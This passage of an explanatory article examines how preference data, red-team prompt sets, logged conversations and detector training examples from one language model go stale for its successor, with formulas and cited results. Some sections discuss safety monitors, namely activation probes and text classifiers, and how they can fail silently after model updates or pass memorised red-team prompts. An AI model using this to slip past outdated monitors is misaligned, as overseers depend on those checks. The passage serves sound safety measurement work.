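# How quickly data from one AI model goes stale for training and testing its successors

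## Why developers reuse data from earlier models

Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, replace them often, sometimes within months. The data they use to train and test a new model tends to be older than the model. It includes responses that an earlier model wrote, prompts that testers wrote to make an earlier model misbehave, and records of what users asked it. Such data can go stale, meaning that changes since it was created have made it less useful for a particular purpose. How quickly that happens depends on the purpose and on how much the new model differs from the old one, so there is no reason to expect all of the data to go stale at the same rate.

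Take an invented developer that has run a chat assistant on model A for a year and is about to replace A with model B. It holds four stores of data from A's time:

1. Preference pairs: 50,000 prompts, each with two responses from A and a paid annotator's judgement of which is better.
2. Red-team prompts: 5,000 prompts that got A to produce something the developer forbids.
3. Logged conversations: several million exchanges between users and A, without names or account details.
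4. Labelled examples: 1,000 conversations with A, half of them harmful, on which the developer trained its misbehaviour detectors.

B did not exist when the developer gathered any of this.

### Training on preferences

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and reward. A policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability, depending on the situation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with a thermostat, where the situation is the room's temperature and the actions are turning the heater on or off. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the whole response, so the policy is the model itself, viewed as a rule that assigns probabilities to responses given a prompt.

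Developers turn a model that only continues web text into an assistant by training it further (fine-tuning). Much of this training uses comparisons between answers, because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, and nobody has managed to write down a formula for what people want. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes the classic method. Contractors wrote sample answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Finally, the language model wrote new responses, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm adjusted the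 language model to produce higher-scoring responses.

Reward models commonly rest on the Bradley–Terry formula. If two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the chance that a person prefers response 1 is

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a response that scores 2 points higher has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the recorded judgements as closely as possible. It uses only the responses in the dataset, so a score for a very different response is an extrapolation. This is one reason developers reduce the reward by a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of responses on which the reward model is accurate.

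The same paper introduced a way of doing without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes each pair and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen reference model. With π for the policy in training, π_ref for the reference, y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one, the method minimises the average over all pairs of

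−log σ( β log [π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − β log [π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)] ).

Here σ is the logistic function, which also appears in the Bradley–Terry formula, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

Where the hypothetical developer uses A's data depends on the training method. With DPO, B learns directly from A's responses and doesn't have to generate any of its own during training. With a reward model, B generates its own responses, but the model that scores them was trained only on A's.

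### On-policy and off-policy data

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to drink alcohol while taking a certain painkiller. Model A gives a curt warning six times in ten and a rambling paragraph with no warning the other four times. An annotator prefers the curt warning, and the developer saves both replies as a preference pair. Model B nearly always answers with a short list of risks and would produce either of A's replies perhaps once in a thousand tries.

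When the developer collected this pair to train A, it was on-policy data because both responses were samples from the model in training. For B, the same pair is off-policy data because the responses came from another source. The ranking covers two replies that B hardly ever gives and leaves out the list B gives instead. Whether data is on-policy therefore depends on both the dataset and the model, so a developer can turn on-policy data into off-policy data just by training the model further.

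In the textbook's chapter on preference data, Lambert notes that "on-policy" has a strict sense and a looser one. In reinforcement learning, it strictly means data from the most recent version of the policy, counting every update as a new version. People who collect preference data also use it for data from any model in the current family. The strict sense is better for studying how data ages, because under the looser one the developer could call A's pairs on-policy for B just because the two models share a brand name.

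Actual training recipes fall at many points between the extremes. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates offline training, where the developer has only a fixed, previously collected set of comparisons, from online training, where it can gather more as the model changes. InstructGPT used a mixture, with most comparisons coming from models at the imitation stage and some from models that had been through reinforcement learning. For Llama 3, Meta trained mainly on the newest batches of preference data, collected with the best models from earlier rounds. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), this brought the data closer to the policy in each round. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes its preference data as on-policy, though the pairs compare the model's own completions with the outputs of other language models. *Olmo 3* (2025) takes responses from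 a different model, Qwen3 32B, and pairs them with deliberately worse ones.

### Red-teaming, logs and detectors

Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose, by hand or with another program, to find harmful outputs and then train the model not to produce them. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large effort at the AI company Anthropic, which recruited 324 crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with an assistant and try to make it behave badly. At each turn the worker saw two possible responses and picked the more harmful one, so the attacks also produced preference pairs. Reuse across models was part of the design from the start, since the researchers used the comparisons from attacks on one model, a 52-billion-parameter assistant with no safety training beyond its prompt, to train the preference models behind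 two other, safer kinds of assistant. When a developer keeps the attacks to run again later, they form a red-team prompt set.

Developers reuse logged conversations for a different reason, to see what ordinary users do. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI takes a past conversation up to the end of a user's message (the prefix) and asks the new model for the next response. The researchers call these prefixes off-policy because the old model wrote the earlier assistant turns, and the user's later messages are reactions to them.

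Developers use the labelled examples for detectors that check for misuse or misbehaviour while the assistant is running. A text classifier classifies the prompt, the response or both. It may be a small model trained for this one job, or a general language model instructed to do the same task. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the monitored model's activations as input. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a language model computes for every token (a word or piece of a word) as it processes text.

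*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes for its Gemini models. The researchers run labelled prompts through the language model, save the activations at one layer near the middle, and train the probe to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The simplest probe learns one weight for each number in a token's activations, computes the weighted sum at every token, and averages the sums over the prompt. If the result, after a fixed rescaling, exceeds a chosen threshold, the system intervenes. The probe adds very little to the cost of running the language model, which has to compute the activations anyway. Checking every exchange with a second language model of comparable ability could double that cost.

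The difference matters when B replaces A. A classifier built on A's conversations can run on B's without any change. A probe's weights, however, refer to particular positions in A's activations, so if B's activations contain a different number of values, the old probe will not run at all. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) describes text-level guardrails as easier to reuse across models and activation monitors as tied to the internal geometry of one checkpoint.

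### Three kinds of successor

"The new model" can mean quite different things, and the same old data may suit one and fail another.

A later checkpoint is a copy of the model saved further along in the same training run. Each update changes the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) only slightly, but a run contains many updates. If B generates a batch of responses on Monday during training, it is already a different policy by the time it trains on them on Tuesday.

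Fine-tuning trains a finished model further for some purpose, such as customer service or stricter refusals. The architecture and vocabulary don't change, so layer 12 of the old model still corresponds to layer 12 of the new one, even though what that layer computes may have changed. Often the developer trains only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Duan describes fine-tuning and quantisation (storing the same weights at lower precision to make the model cheaper to run) as routine changes that happen after a detector is in place.

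For a new release, the developer trains a model from scratch, or at least changes enough that the parts of the old and new models may not correspond. The two may differ in size, architecture, training text and style of answering. The invented model B is a new release relative to A. Outsiders often cannot tell which kind of change a new version number reflects, because companies seldom publish the details.

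### What makes old data worth keeping

The most obvious reason to reuse data is that new data is expensive. Lambert estimates that a fairly small contract for human preference data costs about $500,000, with delivery in weekly batches over six weeks, and warns that teams may have to discard much of the early material. Buyers must book annotators for mathematics or programming weeks ahead, so a team whose model is delayed by a month cannot easily postpone the order. Red-teaming by crowdworkers is cheaper. Ganguli and colleagues paid most of their crowdworkers between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. At that rate, wages alone for their 38,961 attacks would total roughly $58,000 to $74,000.

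For the detectors, a shortage of examples is a bigger obstacle than wages. Serious misbehaviour is rare in ordinary use, and Williams and colleagues count it per 100,000 turns of conversation. Their threshold for noticing a new kind of misaligned behaviour was about 0.003%, or three turns in 100,000. Duan's larger datasets contain 500 positive examples each. Finding 500 real cases at that rate would require searching about 17 million turns, with a reliable way of recognising the cases, so developers are reluctant to discard such a collection.

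A model has no users before its release, so any realistic sample of what people will ask it must come from users of another system. Most of the training prompts for OpenAI's InstructGPT came from customers trying out an earlier version. The very first version had no such customers, so labellers had to make up prompts for it.

Reusing data also lets developers compare models. If the developer runs A and B on the same 5,000 red-team prompts, a difference in the results reflects the models and not the difficulty of the questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) documents several tests of this sort. One uses a fixed set of adversarial prompts that attacker models had generated against past GPT models. Another draws on real conversations that OpenAI's existing models had not yet handled well. OpenAI also reran attacks from earlier testing periods as regression tests, which check that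 an old fault has not returned. Because policies, graders and datasets change, OpenAI advises against direct comparison with scores in earlier cards. It has also dropped two older tests of resistance to hidden instructions because recent models score too high for the results to be informative.

### How reuse might go wrong

A's preference pairs may provide little information about the responses B gives, as with the painkiller question. Rafailov and colleagues recognized a version of this problem when they proposed DPO. They expected developers to want to reuse public preference datasets, but they designed the method on the assumption that the reference model wrote the responses. When the model that wrote them is unavailable, they suggest first training the reference model on the preferred responses, which reduces the mismatch but doesn't eliminate it.

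Researchers disagree about how much the gap matters. Lambert reports that practitioners assume the best preference data is on-policy, but concedes that the need for it "is not well documented". *Olmo 3* builds on a rival idea, that the contrast in quality between the two responses in a pair matters more than the quality of either. If that is right, A's pairs could be useful for training B even though B would never have written them, provided the better response is better in a way that B still has to learn.

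The stored red-team prompts were selected because they worked on A. B may refuse all of them because the developer trained it on similar attacks, and still have weaknesses that A's testers had no reason to look for. The prefixes of the logged conversations reflect A's habits, and the requests reflect what people thought worth asking A. Users who find that B can do more will presumably ask for more.

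The detectors can fail without any visible error. If the text classifier learned to recognise harmful answers in A's style, it will still return scores for B's answers, even if those scores no longer mean anything. A probe will also still produce scores after a fine-tune, because the activations have the right length. The developer will discover the fault only by testing the detector on fresh labelled examples from the new model, and collecting those is the work it hoped to avoid by reusing old data.

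## What it means for data to be stale, and how to measure it

The same data, at the same age, can be stale for one purpose and fine for another. Suppose B refuses all 5,000 of the stored red-team prompts. They no longer help the developer find faults, but they still work as regression tests.

To put a number on staleness, the developer needs a metric that suits the purpose and some fresh data for comparison:

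staleness = result with n fresh examples − result with n old examples,

where both results concern the new model. For preference pairs, the result might be how often people like B's answers after training. For a detector, it might be the AUC, the probability that the detector scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one. A poor result with the old data is not enough, since fresh data might have done just as badly.

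Some of any measured difference between two models' outputs is noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures this noise with a null test, which compares two independent samples from one unchanged model as if they came from different models. A difference between models counts as a real change only if it is larger than the difference found in the null test.

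A difference between current and stale data can also have a cause other than staleness. *DORA* (2026) describes a system that trains a model on some machines while others are still writing responses, so a response may be one update old when the model trains on it. Current responses had a pass rate of 58.9%, compared with 55.6% for responses one update old, but the gap was under 0.6 points among problems of similar difficulty. Hard problems tend to draw long responses, which are more likely to be unfinished when an update arrives, so older responses tend to come from harder problems.

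### Four things that can change

A stored example has a prompt, usually a response and often a label, and a probe also needs the model's activations. Each of these can fall out of date separately:

1. Prompts: users or attackers send a different mix of requests.
2. Responses: the new model answers the same prompt differently.
3. Labels: the same prompt and response now deserve a different verdict.
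4. Internal representation: the same text produces different activations.

Most updates change several of these at once, so the informative experiments hold all but one fixed. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) changed only the prompts when testing classifiers that guess which of four models wrote a text. A classifier trained on answers to UltraChat, a set of mostly synthetic conversations, was right 96.3% of the time on further UltraChat answers but only 89.9% of the time on answers to prompts from real users. A classifier trained on answers to the real users' prompts reached only 91.8% on them, so staleness accounts for only about two points of the 6.4-point fall.

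Responses can change sharply from one version to the next. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures the style of OpenAI's chat models relative to GPT-4o, which scores zero. Verbosity fell from 0.23 for GPT-5-Chat to −0.85 for GPT-5.1-Chat, then rose to −0.58 for GPT-5.3-Chat. Use of bold and italics fell from 0.69 to −0.50 between the first two versions and then barely changed. A classifier fitted to GPT-5-Chat's answers would have had to handle much terser ones from GPT-5.1-Chat.

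Correct labels change when a developer rewrites its rules so that an answer it used to allow becomes a violation. Recorded labels can also change because the developer has replaced the language model that does the labelling. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) point out in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that a judge's score can then change even though the responses stay the same. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty models review submissions to a machine-learning conference. Claude Opus 4.6 favoured accepting 82% of the papers in the main sample, while Opus 5.5, which is seven months newer, favoured accepting 12%. On a larger random sample of 183 papers, the rate fell by 52 percentage points between the two models. Human reviewers favoured acceptance in 31% of their reviews of the main sample, so the older model was far more lenient than people and the newer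 one was harsher.

When the judge model is replaced, how many of the old labels remain usable depends on how the scores changed. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish a shift of the whole scale, a change in the order of the items, and a loss of resolution, where the judge gives different items the same score. Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5. They classify this as mainly a shift of the scale, which recalibration can correct, though 37% of the top-30% selection still changed. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of research proposals the same score, and recalibration cannot recover a ranking among those proposals. Checking for a shift takes little work. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which concerns essay marking, rescoring the same 20 essays caught four of five shifts between judges.

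A model's internal representations can change while its answers stay the same. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that reasons before it answers, on medical advice and varied the share of advice that was subtly harmful. Readings of the model's activations shifted steadily as that share grew, but its answers matched those of a model trained on correct advice until the harmful share passed three-quarters, and the change became clear only at 90%. With reasoning switched off, answers from the same weights also shifted steadily. A probe on such a model could therefore go stale without any change appearing in tests of its answers with reasoning on, the default setting.

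### Cases that are hard to sort

B may refuse the 5,000 prompts because the developer has made it safer in general, or because the prompts got into its training data and it learned to refuse those and little else. The pass rate can't distinguish these cases, because B's answers to the set are the same in both. The cases differ in how B answers attacks outside the set, so the developer has to write new prompts of the same kind. If B refuses these too, the old set is no longer useful for finding faults, but B's pass was correct. If B complies, the pass was wrong, and the old set is also stale as a measure of safety.

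Guo found signs of the same problem among the reviewers. Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 of the already decided papers that it reported recognising, when the expected number was five. Guo therefore based the main comparison on submissions that had not yet been decided.

Sometimes a test goes stale because one of its settings no longer suits newer models. *IatroBench* (2026) measures what models leave out of medical answers, and compares the answers given to laypeople with those given to physicians. GPT-4o gave laypeople worse answers, by 0.82 on the benchmark's scale. Physicians appeared to get worse answers from GPT-5.2 (a gap of −0.52) and GPT-5.4 (−1.27) because those models returned blank answers, which GPT-4o had not done. All 14 of GPT-5.4's blanks and 85 of GPT-5.2's 86 had used up the test's limit of 2,048 output tokens, presumably on hidden reasoning. The prompts may still be good, and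 the first repair to try is a higher limit.

The same drift can also count as a different kind of change depending on how a developer uses the model. Guo removed the scores from both Opus versions' reviews and had each version rate both sets of critiques. Swapping in the newer critiques lowered the accept share by 35 points, and by the same amount when a third model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did the rating. Much of the drift therefore comes from what the newer model writes about a paper. This is a change in labels for a developer that uses Opus to label data, and a change in responses for one that tests Opus as an assistant.

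### Three clocks

Researchers give the age of data in three units. Version lag counts training updates. PSRL's *Fine-Grained Staleness Control*, part of the documentation for a reinforcement learning system, defines it as

v_train − v_gen,

the version now learning minus the version that wrote the response. A long response can begin under one version and end under another, in which case PSRL records the version at the start and so reports the largest lag. The second clock counts releases, and the third is calendar time.

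A training method that works with responses 100 updates old may not work with responses from the previous release. That depends on how many updates separate the releases and how far each update moved the model, and the size of those moves varies enormously. A common measure of how far a model has moved is the KL divergence, the average of log(p/q) over text drawn from p, where p and q are the probabilities that two models give the same text. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports a reinforcement learning run in which the divergence from the starting model was 0.013 over the first 20 updates and reached 0.084 by the end. In four other runs, at a low learning rate, it was still near 0.0002 after 94 to 421 updates.

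Even within one training run, the divergence between two checkpoints' outputs need not grow in proportion to the number of updates between them. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) compared checkpoints published throughout the Pythia models' training. Late in training, the squared distance between weights grew roughly in proportion to the number of updates, but the divergence between outputs grew only as about the 0.2 power of that number, so ten times as many updates produced about 1.6 times the divergence.

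Releases also differ in how much they change a model's behavior. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026), which scores models on traits such as sycophancy, finds that the newer model scored lower in 26 of 30 comparisons across major versions, while differences between point releases looked like chance. Point releases can still matter, since GPT-5.1-Chat was one and its style changed abruptly. In Guo's main sample, the accept share over five successive versions of Opus was 82%, 46%, 54%, 17% and 12%. Release order does provide some information. In *The One-Word Census* (2026), models' one-word answers became more conventional with successive releases, but the correlation within families was only −0.27.

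Calendar time is the loosest of the three, because a model can change while its name stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) queried 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and compared the probabilities they returned for a single token. On local copies of models, the method could detect one step of fine-tuning. Suspected changes averaged 0.8 per endpoint per year at the host Chutes and 2.2 at the host Fireworks, though some may reflect new hardware or software rather than new weights. Calendar time matters most for prompts, because a new style of attack can spread among users in a month when no model changes.

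### What old responses are worth to one estimator

For responses, theory supplies an exact measure of age that needs no clock. Suppose the developer wants the average of some score f, such as the rate of harmful answers, over B's responses, but has only n responses from A. It can correct for the difference by giving each response y an importance weight,

w(y) = p_new(y) / p_old(y),

where both probabilities are conditional on the prompt. A response that B is twice as likely to give counts double. The average of w·f over A's responses is then correct in expectation, provided A has some chance of writing everything that B might.

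The price is variance. If a few responses have huge weights, the average rests on those few. Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, express this through the effective sample size,

n_eff = n / E[w²] = n · exp(−D₂),

where the expectation is over the old model's responses and D₂ = log E[w²] is the order-2 Rényi divergence of the new model from the old. D₂ is zero when the two models are identical and is never smaller than the KL divergence. They prove that the variance of the weighted average is at most M²/n_eff, where M is the largest absolute value f can take. With fresh responses the corresponding bound is M²/n.

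A language model writes one token at a time, so the weight of a response is the product of its per-token ratios. If the tokens are independent and each adds the same amount d to D₂, a response of T tokens has D₂ = T·d. At 0.01 nats per token, a 500-token response has a D₂ of 5 nats, and 10,000 such responses have an effective sample size of 10,000 · e^−5, or about 67. If the responses are 50 tokens long, D₂ is 0.5 nats and the effective sample size is about 6,100.

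| D₂ per token | 10,000 responses of 50 tokens | 10,000 responses of 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 nats | 9,500 | 6,100 |
| 0.01 nats | 6,100 | 67 |
| 0.08 nats | 180 | less than 1 |

The bottom row is plausible. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats per token after a DPO run that it treats as mild drift, and D₂ would be at least as large. If the 0.0002 from the slow runs in *Closing the Loop* is also per token, 10,000 long responses would still count as more than 8,000, since D₂ is about twice the KL divergence when both are small.

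In practice, two models differ more at some tokens than at others. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics and found nearly the same probabilities at more than 83% of token positions under one training recipe and more than 98% under another. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, spread the changes much more widely. Unevenness alone would not affect the arithmetic, which depends only on the total difference. But the differences were largest near the start of a response, so a short answer may contain a disproportionate share of them, and the contrast between the two columns is probably too large.

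The formula can give a misleadingly high effective sample size when applied to stored data. In the painkiller example, A gave one reply six times in ten and the other four times. If B would give each of them once in a thousand tries, ten of A's replies have weights of about 0.0017 and 0.0025. The usual estimate of the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is then 9.6 out of 10, even though the replies contain nothing about what B does 99.8% of the time. The problem shows up in the average weight, which should be near 1 but is 0.002.

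A tiny effective sample size is a reason to reject only this way of using the data. The bound covers the worst possible f, and a particular score may behave much better. Other estimators accept some bias for stability. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues, 2026) weights each token by its own ratio instead of multiplying the ratios along the response, so length by itself does not lower the effective sample size. (Token-by-token comparison is undefined when two models have different vocabularies, as a new release and its predecessor may.) *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does multiply the ratios along the response. At a lag of 10 updates, the effective sample size collapsed, followed by the model's accuracy. When the researchers shrank the learning rate in step with the effective sample size and also changed the baseline they subtract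 from the reward, training stayed stable at lags of up to 128 updates.

Many uses of old data don't involve estimating an average over the new model's responses. DPO computes no such weights, and reward models can do without them, though some versions add them. A harmful answer from A is still a correct example of a harmful answer for a text classifier, however unlikely B is to write it. A red-team prompt contains no old response to reweight. In principle the formula also applies to prompts, and *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) studies its use when the inputs have shifted, but nobody knows the probability that a user will send a given prompt.

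### How far related models' outputs differ

Importance weights require both models' probabilities, which outsiders seldom get. A cruder method needs only text. It trains a classifier to tell which model wrote a response, and if the models write alike, the classifier will do no better than chance. Sun and colleagues collected 11,000 responses from each of five 2024 chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and held back 1,000 per model for testing. Their classifier identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Much of the signal comes from surface features such as word choice and formatting. According to the summary in *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026), accuracy was still 88.9% with the words in random order and 73.1% with formatting marks alone.

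Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. Sun and colleagues' classifier fell to 59.8% accuracy among four sizes of Qwen2.5, compared with 25% for guessing, and its accuracy on pairs of sizes ranged from 63.1% to 85.5%. The stage of training mattered more than size. The classifier could distinguish the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 before and after instruction training 96.8% of the time. When only the method of sampling from a single model changed, accuracy was between 50% and 60%.

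*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) compared successive versions of Meta's Llama models, which the earlier experiments did not do. It used a simpler classifier with far less training text, so its figures are not comparable with the earlier ones. The classifier could tell Llama 3.1 70B from Llama 3.3 70B 66.4% of the time and from Llama 4 Maverick 72.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It was less accurate at telling the 8B and 70B models of the 3.1 generation apart, at 61.4%. A new generation often changed the writing more than a change of size did.

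Classifier accuracy sets only a weak upper limit on the value of old responses. If a classifier distinguishes two equally common sources with accuracy a, E[w²] must be at least 1 + 4(2a − 1)². For the two 70B Llamas this is 1.43, so 10,000 old responses are worth at most about 7,000 new ones to the weighted estimator. They could be worth far less, since a better classifier might find differences that this one missed. How easily models can be told apart also depends on the prompts. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* notes that the fingerprinting tool LLMmap identifies 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy from eight specially crafted queries. Modarres and colleagues found that eight unrelated models were easy to tell apart when they gave arguments or advice (95.3%) but much harder when they rewrote a given text (35.9%). Old responses to rewriting requests may therefore age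 more slowly, though they did not test this.

Kishino and colleagues measured how far apart models are by comparing the probabilities they assign to the same 10,000 texts. Late in training, checkpoints 1,000 updates apart differed by 0.01 to 0.05 bits per byte. The median difference was 0.40 between a model and its fine-tuned descendant, 0.95 between randomly chosen models of the same type, and 2.2 between randomly chosen models of any type. Quantising a model to 8 bits changed it by 0.44, about as much as fine-tuning. At roughly four bytes per token, 0.40 bits per byte is about 1.1 nats per token, more than ten times the figure for the DPO run. The texts were general documents rather than the models' own answers, and some public fine-tunes are drastic, so the fine-tuning figure should not be used as an estimate for an ordinary update.

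Small changes between model versions can add up unnoticed. Modarres and colleagues trained adapters for two 8-billion-parameter models and applied them at strengths from 5% to 100%. For Llama, their classifier could barely distinguish most settings from the one just before, but it separated the adapted model from the original more easily as the strength rose. A developer that compares each version only with its immediate predecessor could pass every check and still end up with data from a model that writes quite differently from the current one.

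## Training a model on responses an earlier model wrote

If the developer trains B on A's preference pairs, B learns from responses it would rarely write. Some studies measure the harm from this within a single training run, where the responses are a known number of updates old. Others compare a model's own responses with those of a different model. Most of these studies use open models with between 0.4 and 32 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

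### The argument for a model's own responses

The usual argument for on-policy data has four premises:

1. What matters is the average quality of the responses that the model itself will give.
2. A judgement of a response mainly changes how likely the model is to give that response, or one close to it.
3. Samples from the current model contain its responses in the proportions in which it gives them. Samples from an earlier model don't.
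4. Reweighting the earlier model's samples to correct the proportions becomes too noisy once the two models are far apart.

If all four hold, a judgement of one of B's own responses improves B more, on average, than a judgement of one of A's.

The premises follow the mathematics of reinforcement learning closely. Training tries to maximise the expected reward E[r(y)] over responses y that the policy π gives, and the direction of steepest improvement is

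E[ (r(y) − b) · ∇ log π(y) ],

where b is a baseline, such as the average reward. Both averages run over responses from the current π. After an update, older responses come from slightly the wrong distribution. Importance weights can correct for this only while the two policies are close, since their variance grows without bound as the policies diverge, as *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes.

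Premise 2 is open to doubt. The same weights produce all of a model's responses, so if B learns from one of A's replies that the warning should come first, it could apply that to its own lists of risks. The argument also assumes that the model already gives good responses some of the time. *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model's own abilities limit the quality of its on-policy data. If B always gets a certain drug interaction wrong, ranking ten of its own replies won't produce a correct explanation, but a response from elsewhere might contain one. The argument is therefore stronger for correcting a model's frequent faults than for teaching it something new.

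It also leaves out the time spent waiting for new responses. *Prosperity before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) mentions software-engineering tasks on which generating a small batch of attempts, including running the code, can take more than 100 minutes. If a developer requires fresh responses for every update, its training machines sit idle during that time.

### What DPO does with two unlikely responses

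Because standard DPO doesn't sample from the model in training, nothing in the method checks whether the model would give either response in a pair. For one pair, let

m = log [π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − log [π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)],

so that the loss is −log σ(βm). At the start of training π equals π_ref, m is zero, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. It has this value whether the model gives the two responses half the time or once in a billion tries.

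Take the painkiller question again, where B gives each of A's two replies once in a thousand tries and otherwise gives a list of risks. With β = 0.1, the three outcomes below the starting row in this table all have the same loss:

| | Curt warning (preferred) | Rambling reply (rejected) | List of risks | Anything else | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0% | 0.693 |
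| Preferred rises, rejected falls | 0.2% | 0.05% | 99.75% | 0% | 0.626 |
| Both fall | 0.05% | 0.0125% | 99.94% | 0% | 0.626 |
| Both fall, and so does the list | 0.05% | 0.0125% | 50% | 49.94% | 0.626 |

In the second and third rows, B has learned the annotator's preference, and users would notice no difference. In the last row, half of B's answers are something no annotator ever saw. The loss depends only on the two replies in the pair, so the outcome is determined by how the change spreads through B's shared weights. The penalty for moving away from the reference model doesn't help much here, because DPO applies it only through the same two replies.

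The gradient shows how training can also stall. It is

−β · σ(−βm) · [ ∇ log π(y_w) − ∇ log π(y_l) ],

and the factor σ(−βm) starts at one half and shrinks as m grows. Suppose the rejected response is 500 tokens long and training lowers the log-probability of each token by 0.1, which is a cut of about 10%. Then m is 50, and with β = 0.1 the factor drops to 0.0067. The pair has almost stopped contributing, although the preferred response may be no likelier than before.

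Researchers have seen both problems. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) explains that methods like DPO often lower the probabilities of both responses and shift the lost probability to responses outside the data. Even when both responses are better than what the model now produces, these methods make one of them less likely. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) warns that preference learning can stall when the preferred responses are very unlikely under the student model. It proposes imitation training on easy questions first, so that the preferred responses are already likely when DPO begins. However, training a model to imitate text far from its own distribution can make it forget other things.

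How often each pair of responses appears also matters. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses where the true preferences stay fixed and only the number of comparisons per pair changes. Depending on those numbers, DPO produces the desired model, the opposite one or no change, even with unlimited data. A's habits determined which replies were compared in its dataset and how often.

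*StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) tests DPO on real translations by older systems that people had corrected. The researchers, at Amazon's translation service, used this data to train GPT-OSS 120B, by far the largest model in the preference experiments described here. In each pair, the corrected translation was the preferred response and the original was the rejected one. The main measure was the share of 5,000 test segments that passed seven quality checks by another language model. DPO changed this share by −0.4 points for English to Hindi and −0.2 for English to Turkish, both well within the noise.

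Their explanation is that the corrected translations were better than the new model's own in a few respects, such as following the house style, but worse in most others. A corrector edits the text in front of them, so the older system's wording remains. Training the new model to reproduce the whole corrected text then teaches it the text's weaknesses along with its strengths.

The researchers replaced the DPO loss with one that tends to lower the probability of both responses but lowers that of the rejected one more. They added one penalty for making the model's own original translation less likely and another for changes at each token. The share passing all checks rose by 14.9 points for Hindi and 4.6 for Turkish, and professional translators found a gain of 13.8 points on a Hindi subset. No single ingredient made a clear difference, and the version without the per-token penalty gained 7.4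 points in Hindi. Although the share passing all checks rose, the share of Hindi segments that passed the accuracy check fell by 5.4 points.

So the old pairs contained something useful that standard DPO failed to extract. But it is unclear how much of the Hindi result came from selection, because the researchers kept only Hindi corrections that modernised the style or fixed punctuation, and left the Turkish data unfiltered.

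### Version lag within a training run

Some systems, such as DORA, write new responses while training on earlier ones. Researchers can then vary the lag between writing a response and training on it while keeping everything else the same, so these experiments give the cleanest measurements of how a response's age affects training.

*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2025) varied the age of the training responses for models that summarise Reddit posts. The main policy was a 410-million-parameter version of Pythia. It generated N batches of 512 responses, then trained on them one batch at a time, so the first update used fresh responses and the last used responses N − 1 updates old. N ranged from 1 to 64, and each run had 256 updates in total. A larger reward model judged the summaries in place of humans, and the win rate was the share that it preferred to human-written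 ones.

The first experiments used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The win rate fell roughly with the logarithm of N, and N = 1 and N = 2 gave nearly the same result. Runs at every N fell on about the same curve when win rate was plotted against how far the model had moved from its starting point. Old responses therefore slowed PPO down but did not make the model drift further for a given gain in quality.

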